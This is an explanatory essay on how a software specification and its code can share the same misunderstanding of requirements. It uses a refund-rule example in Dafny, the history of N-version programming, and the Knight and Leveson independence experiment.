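# When a specification and its code share the same misunderstanding of the requirements

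## What a specification can catch and the error it cannot

A software specification is a precise statement of what a program must do. Programmers write one alongside the program so they can check the program against it. They can run the program on sample inputs and look for results that break the specification, or they can try to prove that no input leads to such a result. Either way, a mistake in the program shows up as a disagreement between two statements of the task, the program and the specification.

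Checking a program against its specification catches an error only if the two do not share it. People usually write both from one description of the task. If they misunderstand that description in the same way, the program meets its specification and passes every check, but the customer still gets the wrong software. Engineers have worried about this since the 1970s, when some began running several programs by different authors side by side and taking the majority output, a technique called N-version programming. The worry has returned because a developer can now ask a single language model for the program, its tests and its formal specification.

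### From intent to code

*Intent* is what the people who asked for the software want it to do, whether or not they wrote it down. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Computer Science* describes it as a cognitive state of customers and users, outside the computer. These people may disagree. *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (2025) cautions that one engineer's idea of the right result may differ from another's.

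*Requirements* state what is intended, usually in ordinary language. Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson, whose 1997 definitions the University of Waterloo's *Terminology* page summarises, treat a requirement as a property "intended to express the desires of the customer", which it may fail to do. A *specification* restates the requirements precisely enough that people can test code against it or prove that code meets it. The philosopher Raymond Turner, whose view the encyclopedia takes up, argues that a text becomes a specification when people give it "correctness jurisdiction" over an artefact, so that if a program and the text disagree, the program has to change.

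To test a program, someone runs it on an input and decides whether the output is right. The *oracle* is whatever supplies that decision, such as an expected value, an assertion (a condition that the output must satisfy), a reference program or a person. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026) gives the example of a function that reports whether a year is a leap year. The function returns false for 1900, and the oracle must get the fact that 1900 was not a leap year from some source. If a developer copies the expected value from the program's earlier output, the test can catch a later change but not a fault that was already there.

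*Formal verification* uses a mathematical proof, checked by a software tool, to show that a program meets its specification. The usual notation goes back to Hoare's 1969 paper *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*, where P{Q}R means that if P is true before program Q starts, R will be true when it finishes. P is the *precondition* and R the *postcondition*. The proof covers every input that satisfies P, whereas testing tries only sample inputs and, as Edsger Dijkstra remarked, can reveal bugs but cannot show that none remain.

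The extra coverage is coverage of inputs. It brings the proof no closer to intent, and a little notation makes clear why. Sion and April (2026), in *Who Verifies the Builder?*, follow Zave and Jackson in letting R stand for the requirement (not Hoare's postcondition), S for the specification, P for the program and W for assumptions about the world in which the program runs. With ⊨ read as "guarantees", correct development needs two things:

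P ⊨ S  and  S ∧ W ⊨ R

A verifier can determine whether P ⊨ S holds, but not whether the other relation holds while R is written in English. Neither relation includes the intent behind R. The team behind seL4, a small operating-system kernel with machine-checked proofs, likewise warns that users may expect behaviour that the proved properties do not capture. *What the Proofs Assume* lists the team's W, which includes working hardware and about 340 lines of assembly code that the proof takes as correct.

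### A refund rule under a misreading

Suppose the owner of a booking service gives a developer a one-sentence requirement: "Cancellations within 24 hours are refunded in full." The owner means a cooling-off period of 24 hours after booking, with no refund once it ends. The developer thinks it means the 24 hours before the event. That makes poor business sense, since it refunds the customers who cancel latest, and someone who knew the trade would probably question it. But both readings fit the sentence, because it does not specify when the 24 hours start or end.

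Ordinary requests often have such gaps. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) gives the example of an instruction to remove duplicates from a list. For the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, this could mean keeping one copy of each number, which gives 1, 2, 3, 4, or dropping every number that occurs more than once, which gives 1, 3, 4.

In Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, the developer of the booking service might write this, counting time in whole hours:

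```
method RefundDue(booked: int, cancelled: int, start: int, price: int)
  returns (refund: int)
  requires booked <= cancelled <= start
  ensures start - cancelled <= 24 ==> refund == price
  ensures start - cancelled > 24 ==> refund == 0
{
  if start - cancelled <= 24 {
    refund := price;
  } else {
    refund := 0;
  }
}
```

The `requires` line is the precondition, the two `ensures` lines are the postcondition, and `==>` means "if … then". The code itself is between the braces.

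The proof covers the code's two paths. On the first, the event starts within 24 hours and the refund equals the price, so the first `ensures` line holds. The second `ensures` line holds trivially because it applies only to earlier cancellations. On the other path, the refund satisfies the second line, and the first holds trivially. The method therefore meets its specification for every possible booking.

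The developer's tests pass as well. If a customer pays 100 at hour 0 for an event that starts at hour 240, then under the developer's reading a cancellation at hour 216 should return 100 and one at hour 215 should return nothing. The program gives those results. These tests are good by the usual standard because they check both sides of the boundary. More tests from the same developer would pass too.

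Now the customer cancels at hour 3. The owner wants to refund 100, but the program refunds nothing. This wrong result on a particular input is a *failure*. The *fault* is the mistake in the program text that causes it, here the condition `start - cancelled <= 24`. Of the 241 whole hours from 0 to 240, the program gives the refund the owner wants at 191. It wrongly refuses a refund at hours 0 to 24 and wrongly pays one at hours 216 to 240, so an owner who tried one or two cancellations in the middle of the period would not notice the error.

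The postcondition that the owner needed begins `ensures cancelled - booked <= 24`. Nothing in the proof points to it, because the verifier never received the English sentence. According to Dafny's official guide, Dafny proves that the code matches its annotations, "assuming they are correct, of course!" Hoare began his argument with the same condition, saying that his method proves a program correct if people can describe the user's intentions rigorously as assertions. The developer's assertions are rigorous, but they describe a different refund policy from the owner's.

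### Five cases

The specification and the code can each be right or wrong, and when both are wrong, they can be wrong in the same way or in different ways. This gives five cases for the refund rule. The last column shows the result of comparing the specification and the code on every input.

| Case | Specification refunds | Code refunds | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | up to 24 hours after booking | up to 24 hours after booking | Agree |
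| Only the code wrong | up to 24 hours after booking | in the last 24 hours before the event | Disagree, for example at hour 3 |
| Only the specification wrong | in the last 24 hours before the event | up to 24 hours after booking | Disagree, for example at hour 3 |
| Both wrong in different ways | in the last 24 hours before the event | until midnight on the day of booking | Disagree, for example at hour 230 |
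| Both wrong in the same way | in the last 24 hours before the event | in the last 24 hours before the event | Agree |

Three of the four cases that contain a mistake produce a visible disagreement between the specification and the code. The mistake stays hidden only when both are wrong in the same way, and the result then looks exactly as it does when both are right.

Repair can also turn a visible disagreement into a hidden mistake. If only the specification is wrong, the verifier rejects the code, and a developer who follows Turner's rule that the specification has jurisdiction edits correct code until it passes. Both are then wrong in the same way. The error can also pass from code to specification, when someone writes the specification by looking at faulty code. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, call such a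 specification "misled" because it passes verification by describing what the program does. They point out that a faithful specification ought to fail verification when the program is wrong.

The table rests on two assumptions. The first is that the comparison covers every input, as a proof does. Tests cover only some. In the case where the code and the specification are wrong in different ways, suppose the customer booked at noon and cancels at hour 20, which is 8 a.m. the next day. The owner wants to pay a refund. The code's deadline passed at midnight and the specification's window has not opened, so both return a refund of zero. A test at hour 20 would pass, even though the two disagree at other hours. With so few possible answers, two unrelated mistakes can easily produce the same wrong one.

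The table also assumes that the specification fixes one result for each input, but many specifications allow several. If the developer had understood the owner correctly but written only the line `ensures cancelled - booked <= 24 ==> refund == price`, a program that refunds everybody at any time would satisfy it. *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a sorting program whose specification requires only that the output be in increasing order. A program that ignores its input and returns an empty list satisfies it. Hoare's notation, P{Q}R, has a similar gap, as he noted, because it does not require the program to finish. His sample program divides by repeated subtraction, so with a divisor of zero it loops forever and still satisfies P{Q}R.

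Wang and colleagues call these specifications "weak". A weak specification can miss a fault in the code even if the specification doesn't repeat it, so a wrong program that passes doesn't prove a shared misunderstanding. Checking a correct program against the specification distinguishes the two cases. A weak specification accepts the correct program, along with many wrong ones, whereas the developer's specification for the booking service rejects it at hour 3. Someone has to understand the rule to write that correct program. Lahiri concludes more generally that the user is the only oracle for a specification.

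### Misreading the rule and miscalculating it

The developer of the booking service misunderstood the rule. When the specification (or the tests) and the code contain the same misunderstanding of the requirements, it is a *shared misreading*. People can also understand a rule correctly but make the same mistake in working it out, which is a *shared reasoning mistake*.

Suppose everyone knows that the 24 hours run from booking, and the system records times in minutes. One person writes the code and another the specification, and both convert minutes to hours by whole-number division, which drops the remainder. A cancellation 24 hours and 40 minutes after booking comes to 1,480 minutes, which converts to 24 hours, within the limit, so the late customer gets a refund. The specification and the code agree, and both are wrong. Unlike the author who misread the rule, though, either of these authors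 would explain it correctly if asked.

A specification usually describes a result without the steps that lead to it, so its author may never face the calculation that the programmer got wrong. Here the author could have written `cancelled - booked <= 1440`, which needs no division, and the proof would have failed on the faulty code. A plainer formula doesn't help if the author has misread the requirement, because the misreading comes before the formula. To catch a misreading, it helps to ask the owner about a concrete case, such as a booking made on Monday and cancelled three hours later with no refund.

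Counting wrong answers does not distinguish shared misreadings from shared mistakes in reasoning. Two programs that both refuse the refund at hour 3 may come from authors who misread "within 24 hours", or from authors who read it correctly but both wrote `>=` instead of `<=`. The text the authors were given is a better guide. If it was clear and complete, most of their shared errors are probably mistakes in reasoning. If it was one loose sentence, some will be misreadings, and the only way to find out what share is to read the programs or ask the authors.

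### Separately written and independent

An obvious defence is to have one person write the specification and somebody else write the code. *Separately written* means that the authors did not communicate. It describes how the work went, and a manager can enforce it. *Independent*, in the statistical sense, is a claim about the results: knowing that one item fails on an input does not change the chance that the other fails on it. If two programs fail on a randomly chosen input with probabilities p and q, independence means

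Pr(both fail) = p × q

If failures were independent, two failure rates of one in a thousand would give a joint failure once in a million inputs, which is why separate authors look so attractive as a safeguard.

Suppose two developers in different cities each receive the owner's sentence and both read it as "before the event". If cancellations fall evenly over the 241 hours, each program fails in 50 of those hours, about 21 per cent. If the failures were independent, the programs would fail together about 4 per cent of the time. Instead they fail together 21 per cent of the time, because whenever one is wrong the other is wrong too. The developers followed the rule against communicating, but they made the same error because they both misread the same sentence.

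Dependence can also make two programs less likely to fail together. A program that never refunds anybody fails only at hours 0 to 24. One that pays correctly after booking but also pays in the last day before the event fails only at hours 216 to 240. These two never fail together, which is better than independence would predict. Independence is only one of many possible relationships between failures, and writing the programs in isolation does not produce it. Probability models from 1985 onwards can be used to calculate how much evidence agreement provides when failures are not independent.

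Sion and April call the two ideas nominal and statistical independence, and apply them to coding agents, language models that write and test software with little supervision. A second agent that writes tests after reading the first agent's code or explanations can inherit its misreading. A second agent that starts afresh avoids this, but if it runs on the same model, it still shares the same training data. Mughal and Bilal similarly rank comparisons between programs by the strength of the independence they assume. Comparison with a separately developed reference program rests on the strongest assumption, comparison among existing programs on a weaker one, and agreement among several programs generated by one model on the weakest.

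## 1975 to 1985: separate authors as a check, and the first warnings

### A proved program with seven errors

In *Programming by action clusters*, the Danish computer scientist Peter Naur (1969) described a way of building programs by turning the overall requirements into groups of statements and assembling the program from those groups. His example was a small text formatter that takes words separated by blanks or line breaks and rearranges them into lines, breaking only between words, filling each line as far as possible and never exceeding a fixed maximum length. Naur stated the problem, wrote the program and published it with his own proof that it met these requirements. No software tool checked the proof.

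In 1975 Goodenough and Gerhart returned to the example of Naur's program in *Toward a theory of test data selection*. They wrote that many programs with published proofs contained significant errors, in reply to the many researchers who held that only proof could validate software. They found seven errors in Naur's program, some minor and some serious, according to *On formalism in specifications* (2016), a blog summary of a later paper on the same example.

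They attributed some of the errors to the specification. No output can satisfy Naur's rules when a word is longer than the maximum line, because the formatter may neither break the word nor print it whole. A proof that considers only words that fit therefore misses the same case as the program. The other errors presumably survived because the same person did the reasoning and checked it. Naur's formatter is an early documented case of a proof and a program sharing an error.

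Gerhart (1976), in *Development of a Methodology for Classifying Software Errors*, a report for NASA, described a collection of errors from published papers that had influenced methods for preventing and detecting errors. She had planned to assess those methods but decided that an assessment was premature, partly because of this collection.

Goodenough and Gerhart's own answer was better testing. They proved that properly structured tests can show that a program has no errors, provided that someone can show the tests are reliable. The theorem does not supply the right outputs, so a tester who feeds the formatter an overlong word still has to decide what should come out.

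Goodenough and Gerhart also wrote a replacement program and a longer, corrected specification in English. Meyer examined that specification in *On Formalism in Specifications* (1985). He thought it was about as careful as an English specification could be, but still found six of his seven "sins" of the specifier in it. Two of them relate directly to shared misreadings. Meyer defines *silence* as a feature of the problem that no part of the text covers, and *ambiguity* as a passage that a reader can interpret in at least two ways.

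His example of ambiguity is a word longer than the maximum length. The corrected text requires the output to correspond to the input up to the point of an error but does not define that point. If the maximum is ten characters and the input is "the extraordinary cat", the output might stop after "the" or include "extraordin". Two programmers who make the same choice will produce the same output, even if the customer wanted the other one.

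Meyer proposed also writing the specification mathematically, then using what the writer learned to produce a shorter English text. Formal notation leads the writer to ask questions they would otherwise miss. For the refund rule, a developer writing a formula must decide when the 24 hours start. A developer who notices that choice will probably ask the owner, but one who thinks of only one reading will write it down precisely without asking. A reader of the 2016 summary objected that many people would ignore the mathematics and work from the English anyway, and that keeping two documents that ought to say the same thing is dangerous.

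### Several programs and a vote

Naur had checked his own work. In 1977, Liming Chen and Algirdas Avizienis proposed N-version programming, in which different people write separate versions of a program so that the versions' outputs can be compared as they run. The idea came from hardware, where engineers install three copies of a component and take the majority output. That works for parts that wear out at different times, but copies of a program contain the same faults and fail together, so the versions have to differ.

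It begins with a single specification, which defines the program's functions, the data formats, the *cross-check points* at which the versions hand over results, the rule for comparing those results, and what the system should do after each outcome of the comparison. Groups that do not communicate then write one version each, using different algorithms and programming languages if possible. A supervising program runs the versions on the same inputs and passes their outputs to a *voter*, which in the simplest scheme selects the most common output.

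Chen and Avizienis conjectured that writing versions of a program separately "will greatly reduce the probability of identical software faults" in two or more of them. Bishop (1995), in *Review of Software Design Diversity*, distinguishes this from the much stronger assumption that the versions fail independently. Separately written versions might rarely contain identical faults and still fail together more often than independent versions would, for instance because some inputs are hard for every author to handle. The reliability figures that made the method attractive depended on the stronger assumption.

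### What three versions buy if failures are independent

Suppose each of three versions fails on a randomly chosen input with probability p. The vote is safe if at most one fails. There are three ways to pick the two versions that fail while the other succeeds, and one way for all three to fail, so under independence

Pr(at least two of three fail) = 3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 3p² − 2p³

If p is one in a thousand, this comes to about three in a million, roughly 330 times better than a single version. This figure slightly overstates the danger, because if two versions fail with different wrong answers, there is no majority and the system can at least report a problem.

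Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) gives the usual approximation that the failure probability of an N-version system is proportional to the Nth power of the failure probability of one version. This is too optimistic for a majority vote among three versions, where the exponent is 2 because two failures are enough to lose the vote. Voting also makes matters worse if the versions are unreliable enough. When three versions each fail independently 60 per cent of the time, the vote fails about 65 per cent of the time.

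The table gives failures per million inputs. Its last column shows the effect of a shared fault, assuming that a tenth of each version's failures come from a misreading common to all three and that the rest are independent.

| One version | Three versions, failures independent | Three versions, one tenth of failures shared |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 28,000 | 33,058 |
| 10,000 | 298 | 1,242 |
| 1,000 | 3 | 102 |

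The shared tenth of failures hardly matters when the programs are poor, but when they are good it accounts for nearly all the failures that remain (100 of the 102 in the bottom row). Voting removes the failures that differ between versions but not those caused by the shared misreading, so here it can never reduce failures by more than a factor of ten, however good the programmers are at everything else.

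Advocates of the method based economic arguments on figures that assumed the versions failed independently. They argued that if voting made the combined system reliable, each version could be less reliable than a single program would have to be, and the savings on validation could pay for the extra programmers. Avizienis wrote in 1984 that combining versions that had not gone through verification and validation might both cut costs and raise reliability. Knight and Leveson mention a suggestion that hobbyists could supply the versions by mail order.

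By then, engineers were using pairs of programs in working systems that had a safe fallback, so they didn't need a third version. On the Airbus A310, two programs controlled the slats and flaps from different microprocessors, and the system disconnected if their outputs differed by more than a threshold. Swedish State Railways ran two programs for points and signals around Gothenburg and turned the signals red if the results differed. Such a pair acts wrongly only when both programs fail and their outputs still agree. If each program fails independently with probability p, the probability of this is at most p². But if both programmers misread the rule about when a train may enter a section in the same way, the results match and the signals can stay green when they should be red.

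### Agreement in place of an oracle

Two versions of a program can also help during testing, before either is installed. For much real-time software, working out the right output for each test is difficult and expensive. Several researchers therefore proposed running two versions on large numbers of inputs, treating an output as right whenever the versions agreed, and having people examine only the disagreements. The comparison serves as the test oracle, and it takes so little effort per case that testers can run as many cases as computer time allows.

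The method finds faults that differ between the versions, including some that a tester with a short list of expected values would miss. It cannot find a fault that all the versions share. If the two developers both read the refund rule as the last day before the event, their programs would agree at every hour, including the 50 at which both are wrong. More tests would not help, because they only raise the chance of finding a disagreement that exists.

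Testing also changes the mix of faults. An experiment at KFK, the nuclear research centre in Karlsruhe, produced three versions of a reactor shutdown program in three languages from one specification. Bishop reports that 12 of the 104 faults its researchers found, about 12 per cent, came from the specification. After acceptance testing 18 faults remained, and 10 of them, about 56 per cent, came from the specification. In ten cases two of the three versions shared a fault, so they could outvote the third. Programmers' slips tend to show up early, while an omission or ambiguity in the specification can pass every test written from it.

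### Checking the specification itself

Writing a specification more than once can guard against a single version misleading everybody. For nuclear reactor safety systems, C. V. Ramamoorthy and colleagues had two specifications written separately in a formal specification language. They used mathematical techniques to check the specifications for consistency and repaired the faults they found before any programming began. Unlike voting, this approach lets a person resolve a disagreement while the customer is still available to answer questions. With the refund rule, two authors who had read the sentence differently would ask the owner. If both had chosen the last day before the event, the check would show only that their formulas were equivalent.

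John Kelly and Avizienis also varied the specification, with a different aim. Programmers wrote 18 versions from specifications in three languages, but one person wrote all three specifications, so "independence was syntactic only", in Knight and Leveson's words. The design can test whether notation affects how programmers understand a specification. It is a much weaker guard against misunderstood requirements, since anything that person misunderstood would have gone into all three specifications. Kelly and Avizienis reported 21 related faults. Knight and Leveson count this as evidence against independence, though the number of faults does not measure how often they made versions fail together.

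Bishop concludes from experiments with more than one specification that relatively formal notations reduced the faults caused by incomplete or ambiguous text. He is less sure about the value of routinely using multiple specifications, partly because they may not be equivalent, in which case programs that follow them faithfully will disagree. He expects most projects to use a single good method unless someone can prove the specifications equivalent, a step Ramamoorthy's group had included.

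The Project on Diverse Software (PODS) shows most clearly where common faults came from. Teams in England, Norway and Finland each wrote a program for a simple reactor protection system, using two specifications and two programming languages among them. The programmers were experienced and the quality control was good. When the researchers ran the three programs against one another, they traced every fault to an omission or ambiguity in the requirements specification and found no design faults.

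There were seven such faults. Five occurred in only one version, because the teams had interpreted the text differently, and two occurred in two versions. A vote among the three versions would have overruled the five, but the two shared faults could have outvoted the correct version. Comparing the versions exposed the loose wording only where the teams read it differently, and nothing in the design controlled whether they would. Seven faults in one small application are too few to establish a general rate, but PODS does show that skilled programmers and good management do not remove this source of error.

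### How the PODS faults failed together

A follow-up published in 1987 measured how far the faults depended on one another. The researchers went back to early versions of the PODS programs, which contained mistakes in programming as well as in interpretation, and arranged them so that they could switch on each fault separately. For every pair of faults they measured the failure rates P_a and P_b and the rate of coincident failure P_ab, and calculated a *dependency factor*:

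D = P_ab / (P_a × P_b)

Independent faults have D = 1. The two refund programs that share a misreading each fail in 50 of 241 hours, always the same 50, which gives D = 241/50, or about 4.8. Programs that never fail in the same hour have D = 0. Dependence among the PODS pairs ranged from strongly positive to strongly negative, far outside the 95 per cent limits for independence in both directions.

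Most of the strongly positive pairs involved the known common faults from the requirements specification. The strongly negative pairs came from two similar functions that each produced a one-bit result. When one program failed, it always gave 1, and when the other failed, it always gave 0, so both could not be wrong on the same input.

Some pairs of programs failed together without any common fault, which the researchers eventually traced to *error masking*. One output was the logical OR of several conditions, so a mistake in calculating one condition could affect the output only when all the others were false. Suppose this happens with probability P₀, and two programs make internal mistakes independently at rates e₁ and e₂. The programs then fail visibly at rates of e₁P₀ and e₂P₀, and fail together at a rate of e₁e₂P₀. Dividing the joint rate by the product of the individual rates gives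 D = 1/P₀, whatever the values of e₁ and e₂. If the other conditions are all false for one in a hundred inputs, the programs fail together a hundred times as often as independence predicts.

A high value of D therefore need not mean that two authors made the same mistake, since the structure of the problem can make two unrelated mistakes cause failures on the same inputs. Bishop argues that some masking will occur in nearly every program.

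### What nobody had tested

Several warnings had appeared by the mid-1980s. Besides Kelly and Avizienis's related faults, Knight and Leveson cite one common fault in practical tests of the reactor project at Halden in Norway, and a report by Taylor of common faults in about half of the redundant software systems in practical use in Europe. They also had a more general reason for doubt, which was that people who solve a hard problem separately tend to make the same mistakes, for example at boundaries.

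None of this settled whether errors in separately written versions were independent, because nobody had designed an experiment to test it. In two of the earlier projects, including Ramamoorthy's, the researchers had assumed independence. They accepted an output as correct when their two versions agreed and did not check it any other way, so they could have missed errors common to both. Other researchers had observed common errors, but their experiments were designed to answer different questions, and Knight and Leveson considered them unfit for any statistically valid conclusion about independence.

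A proper test of independence has to compare the observed rate of coincident failure with the product of the individual failure rates, which is tiny for good programs. If two versions each failed once in a thousand inputs, and failed together a hundred times as often as independence predicts, ten thousand tests would still show no coincident failure more than a third of the time. The experiment therefore needs a very large number of inputs, enough programs that the result does not depend on one unlucky pair, and an oracle other than agreement between the versions. Knight and Leveson used 27 programs, a million test cases and a separate reference program, and found substantially more coincident failures than independence predicts.

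## 1986 to 1997: the Knight and Leveson experiment and the dispute over it

### Twenty-seven programs for one decision

Knight and Leveson asked 27 students to each write a small part of a hypothetical anti-missile system from the same specification. The program receives up to 100 points in a plane, which stand for radar echoes, and decides whether to launch an interceptor. The task came from an aerospace company, and researchers call it the launch interceptor problem.

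The decision depends on fifteen conditions, each true or false for a given input. One is true if two consecutive points are further apart than a given length. Another is true if three consecutive points do not fit inside a circle of a given radius. The lengths and radii vary by input, as does a table that sets which pairs of conditions to join with "and", which to join with "or" and which to ignore. The program signals a launch only if every relevant combination is true. It must also output its intermediate results, so each run produces 241 true-or-false values: a 15 by 15 array, a list of 15 and the launch signal.

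Nine of the students were at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine. Each wrote a program in Pascal. They could consult any reference book but were told not to discuss the project with one another. They e-mailed questions about the specification, and if a question revealed a general flaw, the answer went to everybody. Few such questions arose. An earlier three-version experiment at the Research Triangle Institute had used the same problem and run into ambiguities, so Knight and Leveson had rewritten the specification.

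Every student received 15 inputs with the correct outputs for debugging. Each finished program then had to pass an acceptance test of 200 random inputs. The researchers drew a different 200 for each program, because a single set would have filtered the same faults out of every version. Given the failure rates they later measured, a program of average quality would pass such a test about 87 per cent of the time, and the worst of the 27 would pass about one time in seven.

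Between May and September 1984 the researchers ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs. The oracle was a 28th program, called the gold program. It had already run on several million test cases in the earlier experiment, and they reviewed it again after translating it from Fortran into Pascal. They counted a version as failing on an input if any of its 241 values differed from the gold program's, or if it stopped with an error such as taking the square root of a negative number.

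The students had written good programs. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 succeeded on more than 99.9 per cent of inputs. The worst failed on 9,656 inputs, just under one per cent. Most of the programs were more reliable than the students had guessed.

### Expected and observed coincident failures

Independent programs also fail together now and then by chance, so Knight and Leveson had to calculate how often. Let p1 be the proportion of inputs on which the first program fails, p2 the proportion for the second, and so on. If the programs fail independently, the probability that none of them fails on a given input is

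P0 = (1 − p1)(1 − p2) … (1 − p27)

For exactly one failure, one factor such as (1 − p1) changes to p1, and the 27 possibilities add up to

P1 = P0 × [p1/(1 − p1) + p2/(1 − p2) + … + p27/(1 − p27)]

That leaves Pmore = 1 − P0 − P1 as the probability that two or more programs fail. Over n inputs, the number K of such coincident failures follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in n tosses of a biased coin. For large n this is close to a normal curve, and the statistic

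z = (K − n·Pmore) / √(n·Pmore·(1 − Pmore))

gives the distance between the observed and the expected number in standard deviations.

More than one program failed on 1,255 of the inputs, which gives a z value of 100.51. Any value above 2.33 would have justified rejecting independence at the 99 per cent confidence level.

The expected number, m = n·Pmore, can be calculated from z. Since Pmore is tiny, 1 − Pmore is practically 1, so (1,255 − m)/√m = 100.51 and m ≈ 126. Putting the 27 published failure rates into the formula gives about 127, as does Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?*, a 2026 blog post on the experiment. The programs therefore failed together about ten times as often as independence predicts. The excess is far larger for inputs on which three or more versions failed. The right-hand column below is calculated from the same failure rates.

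| Versions failing on the same input | Inputs observed | Inputs expected if independent |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 551 | about 126 |
| 3 | 343 | about 0.5 |
| 4 to 8 | 361 | less than 0.01 |
| Total | 1,255 | about 127 |

On two inputs, eight of the 27 versions failed.

All the common faults that the researchers found in their preliminary analysis involved versions from both universities, not just versions by students of the same teachers. Version 8, from Virginia, failed on 323 inputs, and version 20, from California, failed on all of them and on 613 others. If their failures had been independent, the expected number of shared failures would have been 0.3. The dependence varied between pairs of versions, and the worst program, version 22, failed together with version 6 on 15 inputs, where 11 would be expected under independence.

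### Two faults that several programmers made

The researchers found 45 faults in all, counting a fault separately in each program that contained it. About half involved two or more programs. Two of these shared faults show how people who never spoke to each other made the same mistake.

Some of the fifteen conditions concern the angle that three points form at the middle point. One holds if this angle differs from 180 degrees by more than a given tolerance. A programmer can calculate the cosine of the angle from the coordinates and then convert it to an angle. Four of the 27 programmers skipped the conversion and compared cosines instead. Between 0 and 180 degrees a larger angle always has a smaller cosine, so the two comparisons seem equivalent.

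The shortcut would work with exact arithmetic, but the specification required all comparisons of real numbers to go through a supplied function that used only the six most significant digits, so that harmless rounding differences would not count as failures. Near 180 degrees the cosine hardly changes with the angle, so rounding it to six digits can erase a difference that is still visible in the angle itself. Suppose the tolerance is zero and the three points form an angle of 3.14109 radians. A straight line is 3.14159 radians, which differs within the first six digits, so the condition holds. The cosine of 3.14109 is about −0.99999987, which rounds to −1.00000, the same as the cosine of a straight line, so the shortcut treats the points as lying in a line and the condition fails.

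Four people made the mistake behind this fault. It caused between 71 and 206 failures in each affected version, but it made more than one version fail together on only eight inputs. The borderline cases probably depended on the order in which each program did its arithmetic.

The other fault concerns three points on a straight line. To detect this, a programmer can choose one point as the vertex and measure the angle between the directions to the other two. For the points (0,0), (1,0) and (2,0), the angle at (0,0) is 0 because the other two points lie in the same direction, but the angle at (1,0) is 180 degrees because they lie in opposite directions. More than one programmer checked only for 0, so their programs missed every case in which the vertex lay between the other two points.

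The consequences depended on how each program used the result. The missing case caused 231 failures in one version and 37 in another, and the first version failed on all 37 inputs that made the second fail. If the two faults had caused failures independently at these rates, both versions would have failed on the same input about once in 117 million inputs.

### A fixed specification

Knight and Leveson blamed the cosine fault on a poor understanding of numerical analysis and the straight-line fault on a poor understanding of geometry. They considered whether flaws in the specification might explain the common faults in general, but in their opinion, "none involve ambiguity, inconsistency, or deficiency in the specification."

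Later writers often suggest that programmers share mistakes because they share a specification. Shape of Code mentions the suggestion and reports no known published study that tests it. It may well be true of other projects, such as the reactor programs in PODS, where every fault came from the requirements text. But citing the 1986 experiment as evidence for it reverses the experiment's finding.

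Their judgement has limited weight because they prepared the specification themselves, and Bishop reports it as a claim based on careful review and the lessons of the earlier experiment. The two faults they describe do support it. The specification says that the program should compare angles, and nothing in it suggests comparing cosines. The missing 180-degree case is a gap in the programmer's analysis, and a clearer specification would not have prevented it.

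The experiment therefore shows that people given the same adequate statement of a task can make the same reasoning mistakes. It did not test whether a specification and its code tend to share a misreading, so that has to be inferred. If separate authors make the same mistakes when the text is clear, an unclear text plausibly gives them one more thing to get wrong together. The experiment did not vary the clarity of the text, so it does not measure this effect.

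There is also an argument against transferring the result directly. All 27 authors were writing programs, and a specification can often avoid the calculation that went wrong, as it could for the refund rule in minutes. Three points lie on a line exactly when

(x2 − x1)(y3 − y1) = (x3 − x1)(y2 − y1)

This formula has no angle and no separate cases for 0 and 180 degrees. Checking the faulty program against a specification that used this formula would reveal the fault immediately.

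The gold program also limited what the experiment could detect. If it had shared a misreading with all 27 versions, the researchers would have recorded no failure. They thought this very unlikely and pointed out that any hidden common fault would only strengthen their case against independence. That is a good answer for a study of independence, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know whether the software does what the customer intended. Bishop reports that in a re-run of the PODS experiment, comparison with new versions revealed a fault common to the original "perfect" programs, caused by an incorrect acceptance test.

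### Different mistakes on the same inputs

Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990), in *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*, located the faults behind each version's failures. In some cases the programmers had made equivalent logical errors, which the researchers took as a sign that some parts of the problem were harder than others. This fits the 1986 questionnaire, in which the students gave surprisingly similar answers about which parts they had found most difficult.

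Other programs failed together although their logical errors were apparently different and sometimes in unrelated parts of the code. Brilliant and colleagues attribute this to special cases among the inputs that cause difficulty at several points of the solution. For example, an input with three points in a line may cause errors in one program's test for a circle and another's calculation of an angle. The researchers concluded that minor changes to the development process would do little to reduce the faults that cause correlated failures.

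The structure of the problem added to the effect. Most of the conditions have the form "there exists at least one set of points such that…", which is a logical OR over many sets. These ORs cause the same error masking that researchers had found in the PODS programs. Bishop reports an analysis in which masking alone could make launch interceptor programs fail together ten to a hundred times as often as independence predicts. He suggests that the problem may be close to a worst case.

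The tenfold excess therefore does not measure how often separate people think alike. The direct evidence for shared thinking is the similar faults, which Bishop sorts into eight groups, the largest spanning four of the 27 programs.

### The critics and the reply

The chief critics were Algirdas Avizienis, who had proposed N-version programming with Chen, and three of his former students, John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph. They argued that a more disciplined process would have given a different result. Knight and Leveson answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, nearly five years after first presenting the experiment, and complained that none of the critical papers had appeared in a refereed journal. The reply quotes the critics at length, but Knight and Leveson chose the passages, so it is an imperfect guide to the critics' case.

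Avizienis called the programmers "classroom programmers" and their process casual. The students had worked alone during a term, whereas his programmers worked in pairs for twelve weeks of the summer on a full-time assistant's pay. Knight and Leveson saw no reason why pay or season should make people less likely to make the same mistakes. They agreed that professionals would be better subjects, but added that none of the university experiments had used them, and that students might well make more random mistakes than professionals. Their only concrete evidence was that the faults of one participant, who had more than ten years of professional scientific programming experience, correlated with those of a student who had no professional experience.

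Joseph objected that 200 acceptance tests are far too few for life-critical software. Knight and Leveson replied that the acceptance test was never meant to serve as the programs' testing. The students had tested their own programs, and the average failure rate was 0.0007, far below the 0.27 in Kelly's earlier experiment, although Kelly may have chosen difficult inputs. More testing might not have removed the common faults. In a study of eight versions, Timothy Shimeall and Leveson found that extensive testing was unlikely to catch the faults that caused correlated failures. Knight and Leveson suggested that this is because the people who construct test data are likely to make the same errors as the programmers.

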